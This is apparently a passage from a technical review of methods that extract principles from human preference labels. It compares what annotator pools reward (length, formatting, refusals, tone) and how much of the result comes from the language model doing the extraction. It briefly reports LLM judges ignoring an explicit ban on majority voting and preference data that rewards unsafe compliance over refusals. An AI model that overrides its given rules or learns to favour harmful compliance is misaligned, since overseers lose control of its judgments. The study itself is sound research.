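| User A, 12 labels | 93% | 83% | 83% |
| User B, 9 labels | 80% | 94% | 89% |

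The gain from a personal constitution, averaged over six runs, was a little over one label for User A and half a label for User B. User B's constitution did no worse on User A's labels than no constitution, so there is little evidence that these two people have conflicting tastes. Findeis and colleagues caution that results would vary for other pairs of users.

The principles seem closely tied to what each person had been talking about. User A's included explaining a joke's wordplay and getting the Beatles' timeline right, and User B's were mostly about giving stories a proper ending. This is partly because the prompt asked the proposing model for rules specific to the samples rather than generic ones. But a developer can't infer much from a rule about the Beatles about what User A would want in a cover letter. To be useful, personal constitutions would have to predict choices on new topics,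 and nine or twelve labels are too few to check whether they do.

### Why explanations of groups need particular care

Findeis and colleagues warn that several explanations may fit a demographic group's labels equally well, and that malicious people could pick whichever one supports a discriminatory claim. Their software displays a warning about misinterpretation whenever it generates a constitution.

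Readers can, without malice, mistake a difference between two lists of principles for a difference between the people who labelled the data. Clifford and colleagues ran the original method on PRISM twice, once with DeepSeek v3.1 and once with GPT-4o-mini, and the resulting constitutions reproduced 65.7% and 66.0% of unseen labels. They chose these two runs because the accuracies were so close. The DeepSeek list included focusing on interpersonal relationships and "understanding of the user's concern", while the GPT-4o-mini list included "practical cashflow management advice" and regular maintenance. If the first list had come from women's labels and the second from men's, many readers would have thought they confirmed a familiar stereotype. In fact, both lists came from the same dataset, labelled by the same group of people.

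The PRISM experiment included repeated runs, and Group A's emphasis on brevity persisted across them, so random variation is unlikely to explain that result. But repeated runs on the same selected pairs can't correct for how the researchers selected those pairs.

### The closest thing to a direct test

No published study appears to have extracted separate constitutions from different demographic groups' labels for the same pairs, which is the test that defines an inherited bias. *Feedback Forensics* comes closest, with a comparison of experts and non-experts in an appendix.

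Findeis and colleagues took 1,000 pairs from MultiPref, which has labels from both experts and non-experts for every pair. They ran inverse constitutional AI once on each set of labels, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Of the 400 candidate principles tested in each run, three passed the filter for the experts and five for the non-experts.

| From the experts' labels | From the non-experts' labels |
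|---|---|
| Provides more detailed explanations | Provides a more detailed analysis |
| Provides detailed explanations and examples | Provides more detailed information |
| Offers practical tips and strategies | Provides more detailed categorization |
| | Uses a structured breakdown format |
| | Uses more varied vocabulary |

No principle appears on both lists, but a preference for detail dominates both. The remaining differences, such as practical tips on one list and varied vocabulary on the other, might reflect expertise or might disappear in repeated runs. One run per group isn't enough to tell. Neither constitution helped the judge reproduce the labels better than it could without one, and most of the candidate principles applied only to particular comparisons.

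In the same appendix, Findeis and colleagues compare the groups in a better way. They had a model judge each pair once on a fixed list of traits, then compared those judgements with both sets of labels, rather than extracting new principles from each set. Verbosity had a strength of 0.23 for the experts and 0.35 for the non-experts, which is about 230 and 350 on 1,000 pairs in the score that inverse constitutional AI uses. Changing the annotators altered the score by 120 points, but the principle would have survived easily in either pool. By the earlier arithmetic, any mixture of the two groups would score between those values, so who did the labelling hardly affects whether this principle enters the constitution.

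This approach could also work for demographic groups, and it needn't be limited to traits researchers thought of in advance. Because the voting model isn't given the labels, researchers could generate candidates from everyone's labels, collect the votes once, and then calculate each principle's score separately for men and women, or for young and old annotators. Any difference in the scores would have to come from the labels, because the principles, pairs and votes would be identical. To estimate how large a difference to expect by chance, they could divide the same annotators into random groups and recalculate the scores many times. They would need to reassign whole people rather than individual labels, because one person's choices tend to be similar.

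Suitable data already exists. In Community Alignment, the dataset from Zhang and colleagues, many annotators judged the same responses. Each annotator picked one response out of four, so a comparison between any two responses could use only the annotators who picked one of them. That would leave few labels per pair but many overall. The survey that accompanied the dataset has the opposite problem. It collected about 5,000 answers per prompt, enough to measure the preferences of quite small groups, but it had only 60 prompts. A principle that applied to 10% of them would be tested on only six, and it would be hard to know whether people were responding to the principle or to something peculiar about those prompts.

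## What different annotator pools turn out to reward

In most datasets researchers have examined, annotators reward longer responses and more formatting. They differ more over refusals, neutrality and tone. But the largest differences are between datasets, which differ in their prompts, responses and instructions as well as their annotators. When experts and non-experts judged the same pairs of responses, they rewarded much the same things.

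### Three ways to look

The standard version of inverse constitutional AI discards principles that apply to few pairs, so it is poorly suited to finding unusual biases. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis and colleagues generated 400 candidate principles from 1,000 pairs, half from PRISM and half from Chatbot Arena, and had GPT-4o-mini vote on them. Instead of discarding all the principles that rarely applied, they selected by hand those that looked problematic, including some rare ones, and tested them on 13,253 pairs from PRISM, Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval.

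Because the researchers chose the candidates by hand, the results mostly cover biases they already thought suspicious. None of the candidates came from AlpacaEval, so a bias specific to its annotators would probably have gone unnoticed.

Movva and colleagues start from the responses instead. They turn each response in a pair into an embedding and subtract one from the other, which leaves a list of 1,536 numbers that people can't interpret. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active components, then reduces each list to 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A feature's value is positive if response A has more of it and negative if response B does.

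GPT-5 reads five pairs with large values for a feature and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the description only if the model's answers correlate with the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed this test. With principal component analysis, an older way of summarising data, about five did.

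The labels come in at the last step, a regression for each feature:

$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $z$ is the value of the feature, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. Because length has its own term, $\beta$ measures how much people like the feature in responses of similar length. Movva and colleagues usually convert $\beta$ into a change in win rate, the predicted difference in how often a response wins when it has more of the feature rather than less.

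*Feedback Forensics* uses a fixed list of 40 traits, such as being more polite or refusing to answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash decides which response in each pair shows more of a trait, and Findeis and colleagues compare its answers with the human labels using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_o$ is the share of pairs on which the two agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The model receives the responses in random order, so $p_e$ is one half and $\kappa$ becomes $2a - 1$, where $a$ is the accuracy of the trait as a principle. Multiplying $\kappa$ by coverage gives the measure of strength described earlier, which runs from −1 to 1.

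Findeis and colleagues fix chance agreement, $p_e$, at one half. This matters for MultiPref, where 77% of the labels favour the response stored second. If they had estimated $p_e$ from those labels, the strength of "more concise" would have shrunk from −0.29 to −0.06, and a clear dislike of short answers would have looked like near indifference.

### How much of the labels the features explain

A list of rewarded features is more useful if it explains most of people's choices. Movva and colleagues tested how well their features did this by using them to predict the labels and measuring the AUC, which is the probability that a model gives response A a higher score in a random pair where people chose A than in one where they chose B. Guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over five datasets, the features reached 0.672, and reward models fine-tuned for each dataset reached 0.766.

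The results behind the average vary widely between datasets. On Chatbot Arena, the features did almost as well as the reward model, at 0.700 against 0.716. On HH-RLHF they scored 0.587 against 0.789, so they miss most of what a model could learn from those labels. Some of what they miss may depend on how a response fits its prompt, which the features largely don't measure. They therefore give a much less complete picture of what HH-RLHF's annotators reward than of what Arena's voters reward.

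Some annotators in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing, and the method did not use these explanations. An LLM judge compared 5,000 of them with the features active in the same pairs and found at least one match in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. One annotator wrote that a list made a planned bike route easier to follow, which matched a feature about lists and prose. However, the judge was instructed to ignore whether annotators liked or disliked a feature, so a complaint about lists would also have counted as a match. The test therefore shows that the features concern things people noticed, but not that the method correctly identified which features they liked or disliked. The 33.3% also suggests that some features, such as giving direct and practical suggestions, are broad enough to match almost anything.

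### Length and formatting

The table shows some results from the bias search in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, with the principles lightly reworded. Each cell gives the principle's accuracy, followed by its coverage in brackets.

| The principle favours a response that... | PRISM | Chatbot Arena | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| is too long and not brief enough | 57.7% (96.9%) | 57.1% (97.1%) | 52.2% (80.4%) |
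| includes redundant material | 35.1% (3.0%) | 39.7% (12.8%) | 44.7% (7.3%) |
| uses a numbered list | 71.6% (17.7%) | 62.3% (45.5%) | 73.4% (12.2%) |
| seems more casual and friendly | 41.1% (74.5%) | 43.3% (61.2%) | 43.8% (67.3%) |
| takes a definite position without nuance | 49.1% (31.2%) | 57.1% (11.4%) | 58.6% (10.8%) |
| puts neutrality ahead of information | 58.0% (46.2%) | 40.8% (10.2%) | 50.0% (2.2%) |
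| is too general and vague | 26.1% (23.1%) | 26.8% (9.6%) | 30.4% (15.7%) |

The wording of the principle in the first row makes the annotators look more careless than they were. 97% of Arena's pairs can't really have contained an overly long response, so GPT-4o-mini was almost certainly just voting for the longer one. When the principle was about redundancy, people mostly chose the less redundant response. The labels therefore show a preference for length rather than padding.

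PRISM's participants favoured longer responses despite the 50-word limit. By the usual count of correct minus incorrect votes, a principle favouring longer responses would score about 149 per 1,000 pairs on PRISM and 138 on Arena, but only 35 on AlpacaEval. A principle favouring numbered lists would score higher on AlpacaEval, at 57, because people there chose them so consistently.

The other two methods also find that people reward formatting. With length held constant, Movva and colleagues estimate that headings, lists and bold text raise a response's win rate by 19 points on Arena. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers the win rate by 48 points. In *Feedback Forensics*, the two most rewarded traits on Arena are structured formatting (strength 0.17) and verbosity (0.16).

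Being "more factually correct" comes third on Arena, at 0.11, but this measurement is unreliable. To check the judge, two of the researchers labelled ten traits in 101 Arena comparisons without seeing its answers. Where they and the judge both marked a trait as applying, the judge's labels matched theirs 95% of the time on which response was more verbose, but only 64% of the time on which was more factually correct. The two researchers agreed with each other on 90% of the factual cases. Some of the Arena annotators' apparent preference for accuracy may be a preference for answers that look thorough, and Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may exaggerate the link between accuracy and the appearance of thoroughness.

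### Neutrality, refusals and tone

PRISM's participants chose the response that put neutrality above information 58.0% of the time, while Arena's voters chose it 40.8% of the time. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because the principle applied to about 3,500 pairs in PRISM and 500 in Arena. Taken literally, though, the result would mean that PRISM's participants prefer neutrality to information, which is hard to believe because they firmly rejected vague answers.

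In PRISM, Movva and colleagues found that a neutral, formal tone raised a response's win rate by 9 points, while asserting definite opinions lowered it by 8. But declining to give any opinion on a controversial subject lowered it by 14, and answering a question about abortion with substantive information raised it by 11. These participants apparently wanted a model that would discuss the subject without taking sides. Training a model on the neutrality principle as written could produce the evasive answers they disliked.

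Findeis and colleagues also report a preference for assertive answers on AlpacaEval and Arena, and describe it as notably common in political contexts. Their figures don't support the claim about political contexts. Principles favouring one-sided or divisive political statements did no better than chance on Arena, and PRISM's participants clearly chose against them. On AlpacaEval, each of these principles applied to about a dozen pairs or fewer.

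The datasets conflict most sharply over refusals. On Arena, refusing a request lowers a response's win rate by 31 points, the largest effect Movva and colleagues found there. They read the pairs in which this feature was strongest and found that the refusals were mostly correct responses to toxic requests, while the winning responses often contained unsafe content. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowers the win rate by 14 points.

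Arena visitors and HH-RLHF's annotators were doing different things, so their different preferences don't show that Arena attracts people with worse values. An Arena visitor who asks for a sexual story presumably wants to read one, and a refusal is no use to them. HH-RLHF's annotators were often trying to provoke harmful responses and pick them out, so the same person could easily favour refusals there and vote against them on Arena.

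*Feedback Forensics* has comparable figures for three datasets. I've converted kappa into the share of pairs in which people chose the refusal over a response that didn't refuse.

| Dataset | Pairs in which refusal set the responses apart | Refusal chosen | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 7% | 12% | −0.05 |
| PRISM | 16% | 34% | −0.05 |
| MultiPref | 5% | 59% | 0.01 |

Arena's voters were far more hostile to refusals than PRISM's participants, but the principle against refusals has the same strength in both datasets because refusals were rarer on Arena. An algorithm that ranks principles by strength would not show this difference. It would probably also leave refusals out of Arena's constitution, since their 7% coverage is below inverse constitutional AI's default minimum.

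Movva and colleagues ran inverse constitutional AI and a sparse autoencoder on five datasets and compared the top ten principles or features from each. None of the ten principles that inverse constitutional AI extracted from Arena captured the preference for unsafe responses. Over the five datasets, 43 of the 50 autoencoder features helped predict the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles tended to be broader, such as answering with creativity and clarity. Some of them still added information when the researchers put both lists into one regression, so an auditor would have good reason to run both methods.

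The three methods give conflicting results about whether Arena's voters like a casual tone. In the bias search, they chose the more "casual and friendly" response only 43.3% of the time. Movva and colleagues report that they strongly favour an informal tone, and *Feedback Forensics* also finds that they usually pick the more casual response. One possible reason is that casual answers are often short, so they may do badly until a regression controls for length. Another is that the voting models applied the trait differently. GPT-4o-mini marked 61% of Arena's pairs as differing in casualness and friendliness, while Gemini marked 12% as differing in casual language. All three methods indicate that PRISM's participants dislike a casual tone, so that finding is much more reliable.

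To compare datasets directly, Movva and colleagues had one model judge the same general features in 10,000 examples from each. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be preferred on Arena and in a collection of Reddit comments that users had voted on, but less likely in HH-RLHF. Reddit's users rewarded a critical stance that emphasised negative consequences, whereas Community Alignment's annotators chose against it. A model trained on a mixture of these datasets therefore learns from conflicting preferences, and a constitution extracted from the whole mixture may include neither side's preference.

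### Why a dataset is a poor guide to its annotators

Movva and colleagues describe each labelled pair as the result of three steps, which they write as a product of probabilities:

$$P(p) \cdot P(r_A, r_B \mid p) \cdot P(y \mid r_A, r_B, p)$$

Each comparison in a preference dataset consists of a prompt, two model responses and a person's label. Only the label is evidence about the annotators, and it also depends on the instructions they were given. Arena and PRISM differ in all three parts, so a difference between their results could come from any of them.

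A feature's strength can be a misleading measure of how much annotators care about it. Formatting has a strength of 0.17 on Arena and 0.09 on PRISM, but when the responses differed in formatting, PRISM's participants chose the more structured one about 73% of the time and Arena's voters about 62%. The strength is higher on Arena because formatting distinguished the responses in 71% of its pairs and only 20% of PRISM's, where short answers left little room for headings and lists.

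Using accuracy instead of strength removes the effect of coverage, but not the other problems. PRISM's participants were often discussing religion or abortion, while many Arena visitors were asking for code or stories, and a numbered list is more useful in some conversations than in others. The two responses may also differ more in structure in one dataset than in the other. People will choose the structured response more reliably if the alternative is a solid block of text than if it has one heading fewer.

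### Experts and non-experts on the same pairs

MultiPref avoids these problems because two experts and two ordinary crowdworkers labelled every pair. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the experts had graduate degrees in the relevant field, and the dataset had 227 annotators in all. GPT-4 Turbo also labelled the pairs.

For *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis and colleagues split the experts' labels into two sets, each with one label per pair, and did the same with the non-experts' labels. The table shows the strengths of the five traits (out of 40 traits) on which the annotators differed most.

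| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |
| More concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |
| More bold and italics | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |

The two responses differed in verbosity in 96% of pairs, so these strengths mean that experts chose the longer response about 66% of the time, non-experts 69% and GPT-4 Turbo 70%. The gap between experts and non-experts is about half that in the smaller comparison of 1,000 pairs, which also used a different judge. In the full dataset, no trait's strength differs by more than 0.08 between any two sets of labels, while the strength of the same trait differs by as much as 0.20 between datasets.

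The two sets of labels from each group never differ by more than 0.02, so MultiPref has enough labels and the gap in verbosity is probably real. But the same people may have contributed to both sets, so a newly recruited group of experts might give different results.

Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts follow simpler rules than experts do, and that GPT-4 Turbo follows simpler rules still. The experts' strengths are between 84% and 94% of the non-experts' on all five traits. This fairly uniform reduction fits the first suggestion, because it would appear if experts gave more weight to things outside the list, such as whether a chemistry answer was right. It would also appear if the experts' labels contained more noise. If experts specifically cared less about length, we would expect a reduction in that trait alone.

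In either case the effect on a constitution would be small, because shrinking every score by a similar proportion leaves the order of the principles unchanged. Experts and non-experts would probably produce the same principles about style, but those principles would describe the experts' choices less well. GPT-4 Turbo's labels differ less uniformly. Its strength for verbosity is almost the same as the non-experts', but its strength is roughly a third higher for formal language and roughly a quarter higher for bold and italics.

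*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) similarly compared people with newer models. It applied the sparse autoencoder method to 27,734 pairs from Community Alignment, Arena and PRISM, and had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash choose between the same responses. The models agreed with the human labels about 70% of the time. All three favoured answers that focused on concrete structures, traditions and measurable processes, whereas people leaned towards flexibility and uncertainty. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also less favourable than people to answers that fulfilled inappropriate or harmful requests, by about six points of win rate.

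The figure for "people" here averages three pools, one of which is unusually hostile to refusals, so the gap over harmful requests might look quite different against PRISM's participants alone. Wedgwood and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 on Reddit comments about law and academia, where it agreed with users' votes only about 30% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.1 may have preferred what Reddit's users disliked, but accidentally reversed labels would also turn the usual 70% agreement into 30%, so this result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

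### Groups within Community Alignment

Annotators differ in more than expertise. Community Alignment records their country, age, gender, education and politics, and Movva and colleagues tested whether the effect of each feature depended on these characteristics. After correcting for the number of features tested, they found 17 cases in which a feature's effect varied significantly with a characteristic.

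| Characteristic | Features whose effect differed between groups |
|---|---|
| Country | Prose instead of a formal template; traditional and cautious choices; gradual preparation; sustainability; technology-based solutions |
| Politics | Cultural or spiritual reflections; sustainability; community; technology-based solutions; food |
| Education | Prose instead of lists; practical suggestions instead of ethical critiques; cultural or spiritual reflections; technology-based solutions |
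| Gender | Prose instead of lists; well-being and relaxation |
| Age | Prose instead of lists |

This is unusually direct evidence that demographic groups reward different features, not just that they give different ratings. But the published table contains only p-values, so it doesn't show which group liked what, or by how much. Many annotators also wrote their own prompts, so groups may have been choosing between different kinds of response. The researchers removed everything that wasn't in English, two-thirds of the dataset, which seriously limits comparisons between countries. The regression also has no term for individual annotators, so a few prolific people with strong tastes could make a whole group look distinctive.

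Movva and colleagues separately measured how much individual annotators differ, which helps to limit how large the differences between groups could be. They estimated the average effect $\beta$ of each feature and its standard deviation across annotators. The preference for prose over lists varied by far the most, with an average of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42. By their estimate, about 18% of annotators prefer prose, so a principle favouring lists would be wrong for them. Choosing different annotators at random would still rarely change that principle. The average in a pool of 20 people would typically vary by only about 0.09, so almost every such pool would favour lists.

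Cultural or spiritual reflections, the feature that varied most clearly with politics, had an average of −0.26 and a standard deviation of 0.21. If annotators were divided into two political groups of equal size, neither group's average could be more than one standard deviation from the overall average, and it would be that far away only if everyone within each group agreed. Even then, the more favourable group would average −0.05 and still lean slightly against such reflections. The same holds for sustainability, with an average of −0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.22. Choosing between two halves of this population would therefore change how strongly the labels opposed these features, but not whether they opposed them. A smaller group could differ by more, so a pool made up entirely of devout annotators might favour cultural or spiritual reflections.

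## Telling annotators' biases from the language model's own

Even when a constitution reproduces most of the labels, a skewed principle in it may come from the language model rather than the annotators. Annotators supply the labels, but a model generates possible reasons for them, words those reasons as principles and classifies which response each principle favours. Researchers can partly separate the two sources of bias by changing either the annotators or the model and keeping the other fixed.

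In the HelpSteer2 pair about a "flurk" in a "glooben", the annotator preferred the longer response because the shorter one seemed snarky and dismissive. A proposing model that saw only the label could easily suggest "select the response that gives more detail". Bell and colleagues also quote a HelpSteer2 pair in which a user asks for an in-depth explanation without naming a topic. One response only asks for the topic. The other asks too, and promises to use simple language, examples and a summary. The annotator again chose the longer response, but because it offered a more structured and detailed plan.

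The principle about detail matches both labels but correctly explains only one. Testing it against the labels can't reveal the mistake, because the annotator would have chosen the same label for either reason.

### How much depends on the model

Clifford and colleagues measured how much the results of inverse constitutional AI change with the model. They ran six models (DeepSeek v3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four from OpenAI) on each of three datasets: AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. In each of the 18 combinations, the same model proposed the principles, voted on them and served as the LLM judge. They extracted principles from 520 pairs in AlpacaEval and 800 in each of the other datasets, and held back 128 and 400 pairs, respectively, for testing.

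All six models voted on the same principles, ten from each proposing model, to isolate the effect of the voting model. Two different models agreed 82.8% of the time on whether a principle applied to a pair. When both voted that it did, they agreed 72.2% of the time on which response it favoured. (The paper's summary gives 73%, which is the figure for a refined set of principles.) When one model repeated the task, it matched its earlier answers 87.0% of the time on whether a principle applied and 80.5% of the time on which response it favoured.

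Changing the model therefore added about eight percentage points to the roughly 20% of votes on which a model disagreed with itself. The weaker models caused much of the increase. DeepSeek v3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o agreed with one another on 78–80% of votes, while GPT-5.4-nano agreed with the other models on only 65–67%. Better models might reduce the problem, although the stronger models may also agree with themselves more often than the 80.5% average.

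These disagreements can easily change a constitution. Suppose a principle applies to 500 pairs and two voting models disagree on 140 of them. Each disagreement changes the gap between the principle's scores under the two models by two points, because one vote counts as correct and the other as incorrect. If the disagreements followed no pattern, the two scores would typically differ by about 24 points. If one model matched the annotators in 90 of the disputed pairs and the other in 50, the scores would differ by 80.

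The voting instructions probably increase the model's influence. Clifford and colleagues told models to be decisive and, when uncertain, to choose the response that fits better overall. For a vague principle, such as one favouring a "conclusive and meaningful resolution", this is close to asking the model which response it prefers.

### Turning votes into a decision

A plain list of principles doesn't settle conflicts between them, so the executor needs a way to do so. An LLM judge reads the list and picks a response. A majority vote picks the response that more principles favour, and a priority vote follows the most accurate principle that applies. Clifford and colleagues also trained a decision tree and LightGBM, which combines many small trees, to predict labels from the principles' votes. The table shows averages on unseen pairs for the original principles and those from ICAI+, their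 refined version of the method.

| Executor | Labels reproduced, original | Labels reproduced, ICAI+ | Agreement with LLM judge, original | Agreement with LLM judge, ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | | |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| LightGBM | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

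The decision tree may do badly because trees are inefficient at counting. Clifford and colleagues prove that, for odd $d$, a tree needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ endpoints to reproduce a majority vote of $d$ principles exactly. For 29 principles, that is 16,384 endpoints.

With the original principles, the LLM judge and the majority vote chose different responses in 26.6% of pairs. Exactly one of them must match the label in each such pair, so the accuracy figures imply that the judge did so in about 57% of them. Clifford and colleagues suggest that an LLM judge smooths over vague wording and fills gaps with its own preferences. If so, where those preferences overrode the votes, they matched the annotators' choices only slightly more often than chance.

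Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, tested how LLM judges handle conflicts between criteria. They gave the judges exact scores on five criteria, so the judges didn't have to assess any text. They told them to declare no winner if each response was better on at least one criterion, and banned majority voting. Six open-weight models got every clear case right but picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts, depending on the model. In the 577 cases where a model picked the same response after the researchers swapped the order of the responses, its choice always followed the banned majority rule.

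Models with reasoning switched on broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 conflicts. But they were given exact scores and an explicit rule, and a typical constitution provides neither. When judges had to read the responses and the criteria left the trade-off open, GPT-6.1-sol failed to state the extra assumption behind its verdict in 29.8% of 400 conflicts. So a recent model may still settle some conflicts using priorities that the constitution doesn't state.

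Another of their results suggests that judging responses on each criterion is at least as hard as weighing the criteria. In MultiPref, people chose between responses and also scored them on separate criteria. Pan and colleagues looked at pairs in which one response scored higher on at least one criterion and lower on none. People preferred the other response in only 0.6% of these pairs when the scores were their own, but in 28.8% when the scores were the average of other people's. A voting model also replaces the annotator's judgement with its own when it decides which response is, for example, more helpful. Its errors could make annotators look indifferent to a quality that they care about but see in different responses.

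### What ICAI+ fixes

ICAI+ changes how the algorithm generates principles. It tests each candidate on up to 100 labelled pairs. After 20 or 50 pairs, it starts to discard candidates that rarely apply or have low accuracy. The minimum accuracy was 55% in most runs. If a principle's accuracy is between 55% and 65%, the proposing model rewrites it using examples of where the principle succeeded and failed. The new version goes through the same test, and the process continues until there are 50 principles.

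The rewritten principles often include conditions. One favours concrete details about features "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format", whereas an original principle from the same dataset favours "more specific hashtags". The rewritten principles also apply to more of the training pairs. With GPT-4o on AlpacaEval, average coverage rose from 15% to 43%. Clifford and colleagues found that rewritten principles reproduced labels better than ones that had only been filtered, so the rewriting itself seems to help.

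Refinement helped the majority vote much more than the LLM judge, and the two became almost equally accurate. Counting votes involves no hidden judgment, but the votes still come from a model, so this gain may not be progress towards a method that anyone can check. Some refined principles favour the "most correct and complete" information, and a voting model might vote for the response it already rates highest. The majority vote would then match the LLM judge more often because both reflect the model's own preferences.

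ICAI+ made almost no difference to whether models interpret principles the same way. Agreement on which response a principle favours rose from 72.2% to 73.0%, well within the margin of error, and agreement on whether it applies fell from 82.8% to 80.9%. Longer conditions give models more to interpret. For example, a principle that favours complete information "unless excessive detail obscures accuracy" requires the voting model to decide how much detail is excessive, which may be what annotators disagree about.

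### When the model already agrees with the labels

Suppose an LLM judge follows the constitution in a share $k$ of pairs, where the principles match a share $a$ of the labels. In the remaining pairs, it follows its own preferences and matches a share $d$. Reconstruction accuracy is then

$$R = ka + (1-k)d$$

Suppose the constitution settles 30% of pairs with 60% accuracy, and the judge's own preferences match 70% of the other labels. Then $R$, the share of all labels the judge matches when given the constitution, is 67%. The principles account for only 18 of those 67 percentage points, so $R$ alone doesn't show that the constitution summarizes the annotators well. If the judge's own preferences would match 70% of all the labels, the judge would do better without the constitution.

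A constitution made GPT-4o slightly worse at reproducing the original AlpacaEval labels. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the model relied on a few compressed principles where its own judgment would have been more nuanced. The principles could still describe the annotators accurately, but the reconstruction score is weak evidence that they do. Clifford and colleagues' comparison of executors doesn't include a judge with no constitution, so their 64.5% doesn't show how much the principles contributed.

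### Correlation and competing explanations

Findeis and colleagues are clear that their method can't show causation. A principle may match the labels without having influenced anyone's choice. Suppose that annotators care only about courtesy and choose the more courteous response 80% of the time, and that the longer response is the more courteous one in 75% of pairs. "Select the longer response" will then match

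$$0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 65\%$$

of the labels. If it applies to 1,000 pairs, it scores 300, although nobody wanted length.

Courtesy itself would score 600 if the voting model always recognised it. But if the model identifies the more courteous response only 70% of the time, with errors unrelated to the annotators' choices, the principle's accuracy falls to 62% and its score to 240, which is lower than the score for length. Traits that models judge reliably can therefore score higher than traits that people care about more. The validation of *Feedback Forensics* suggests that this concern is realistic, since its judge matched the researchers far more often on verbosity than on factual correctness.

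In this example, the preference for length is partly inherited, because annotators who cared less about courtesy would have given it a lower score. But it was the model that described it as a preference for length, so an auditor would be wrong to blame the annotators for liking padding.

Findeis and colleagues reply that a harmful principle is worth knowing about even if no annotator used it, because the labels can be interpreted that way. A reward model trained on them might learn the same rule, which would be hard to find among its millions of parameters. This is a good reason to investigate the principle, since a chatbot trained on these labels could well learn to pad its answers, but it doesn't justify any claim about what the annotators valued.

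Several constitutions can also fit the same labels equally well. Findeis and colleagues compare this to the "Rashomon effect", the statistician Leo Breiman's name for the same problem in other predictive models. The two PRISM constitutions described earlier, one about interpersonal relationships and the other about cash flow and maintenance, are an example. Reward models have this problem too, but two lists of sentences are much easier to compare than two sets of parameters. Findeis and colleagues add that more prominent biases should appear more reliably. A principle that recurs across several runs and models therefore deserves more attention than one that appears once.

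### Whose judgments language models reproduce

If language models share the views of some groups more than others, they could add a demographic bias that the annotators didn't have. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) compared ratings from 23 open-weight models with people's ratings of the politeness of emails, the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the intimacy of tweets. They gave the models no demographic information and measured how closely each model's spread of ratings matched each demographic group's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

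The models matched White and college-educated annotators best, and matched men and women about equally. The average gap between White and Black annotators was 0.047 for models trained to follow instructions, equivalent to moving just under a fifth of the ratings by one step on the five-point scale. For models without that training it was 0.089, equivalent to moving more than a third of them. Some of the gap arises because fewer Black annotators rated each text. It shrank when Occhipinti and colleagues matched the number of raters, but its direction stayed the same for the instruction-trained models.

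Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They collected about 75,000 labels from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and tested which annotators the models agreed with. The table shows which groups the models matched more often, although some differences on politeness weren't statistically significant.

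| Task | Race | Gender | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness (POPQUORN) | White | No clear difference | No college degree |
| Politeness (POPQUORN) | White | Not men | College degree |
| Toxicity (NLPositionality) | Not White | Not men | No college degree |
| Toxicity (Wikipedia) | Not recorded | Men | No clear difference |

No group came out ahead on every task. The probabilities Brown and colleagues report for individual groups were all between 0.46 and 0.55. Disagreement among the human annotators was a much better predictor of whether a model would agree with any one of them. Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representation of particular groups is not a substantial concern.

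The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Occhipinti and colleagues also took their politeness and offensiveness ratings from POPQUORN, and both papers find that models agree more with White annotators on that dataset. The main exception to this pattern is NLPositionality, whose annotators were volunteers and mostly not White. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs* (2024) lists several earlier studies, most of which found closer agreement with White people. The exception, in which GPT-4 agreed more with Asian Americans about hate speech, also used NLPositionality. The evidence for a lean towards White annotators is therefore stronger on POPQUORN than in general.

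*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) provides some evidence from outside these datasets, on legal questions. It compares models' and people's answers about what counts as reasonable in 25 situations. Overall, the models answered more like older, white, male and more educated respondents, but strong demographic alignment on any single question was fairly rare.

This evidence doesn't show that a voting model favours one group's judgments when it compares two responses, because nearly all of it concerns judgments of single texts. A model that rates everything as slightly less offensive than Black annotators do could still agree with them about which of two responses is more offensive. The risk is greatest for principles that contain a contested word. Applying "select the less offensive response" requires the voting model to judge what is offensive, and its judgments may be closer to one group's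 than another's.

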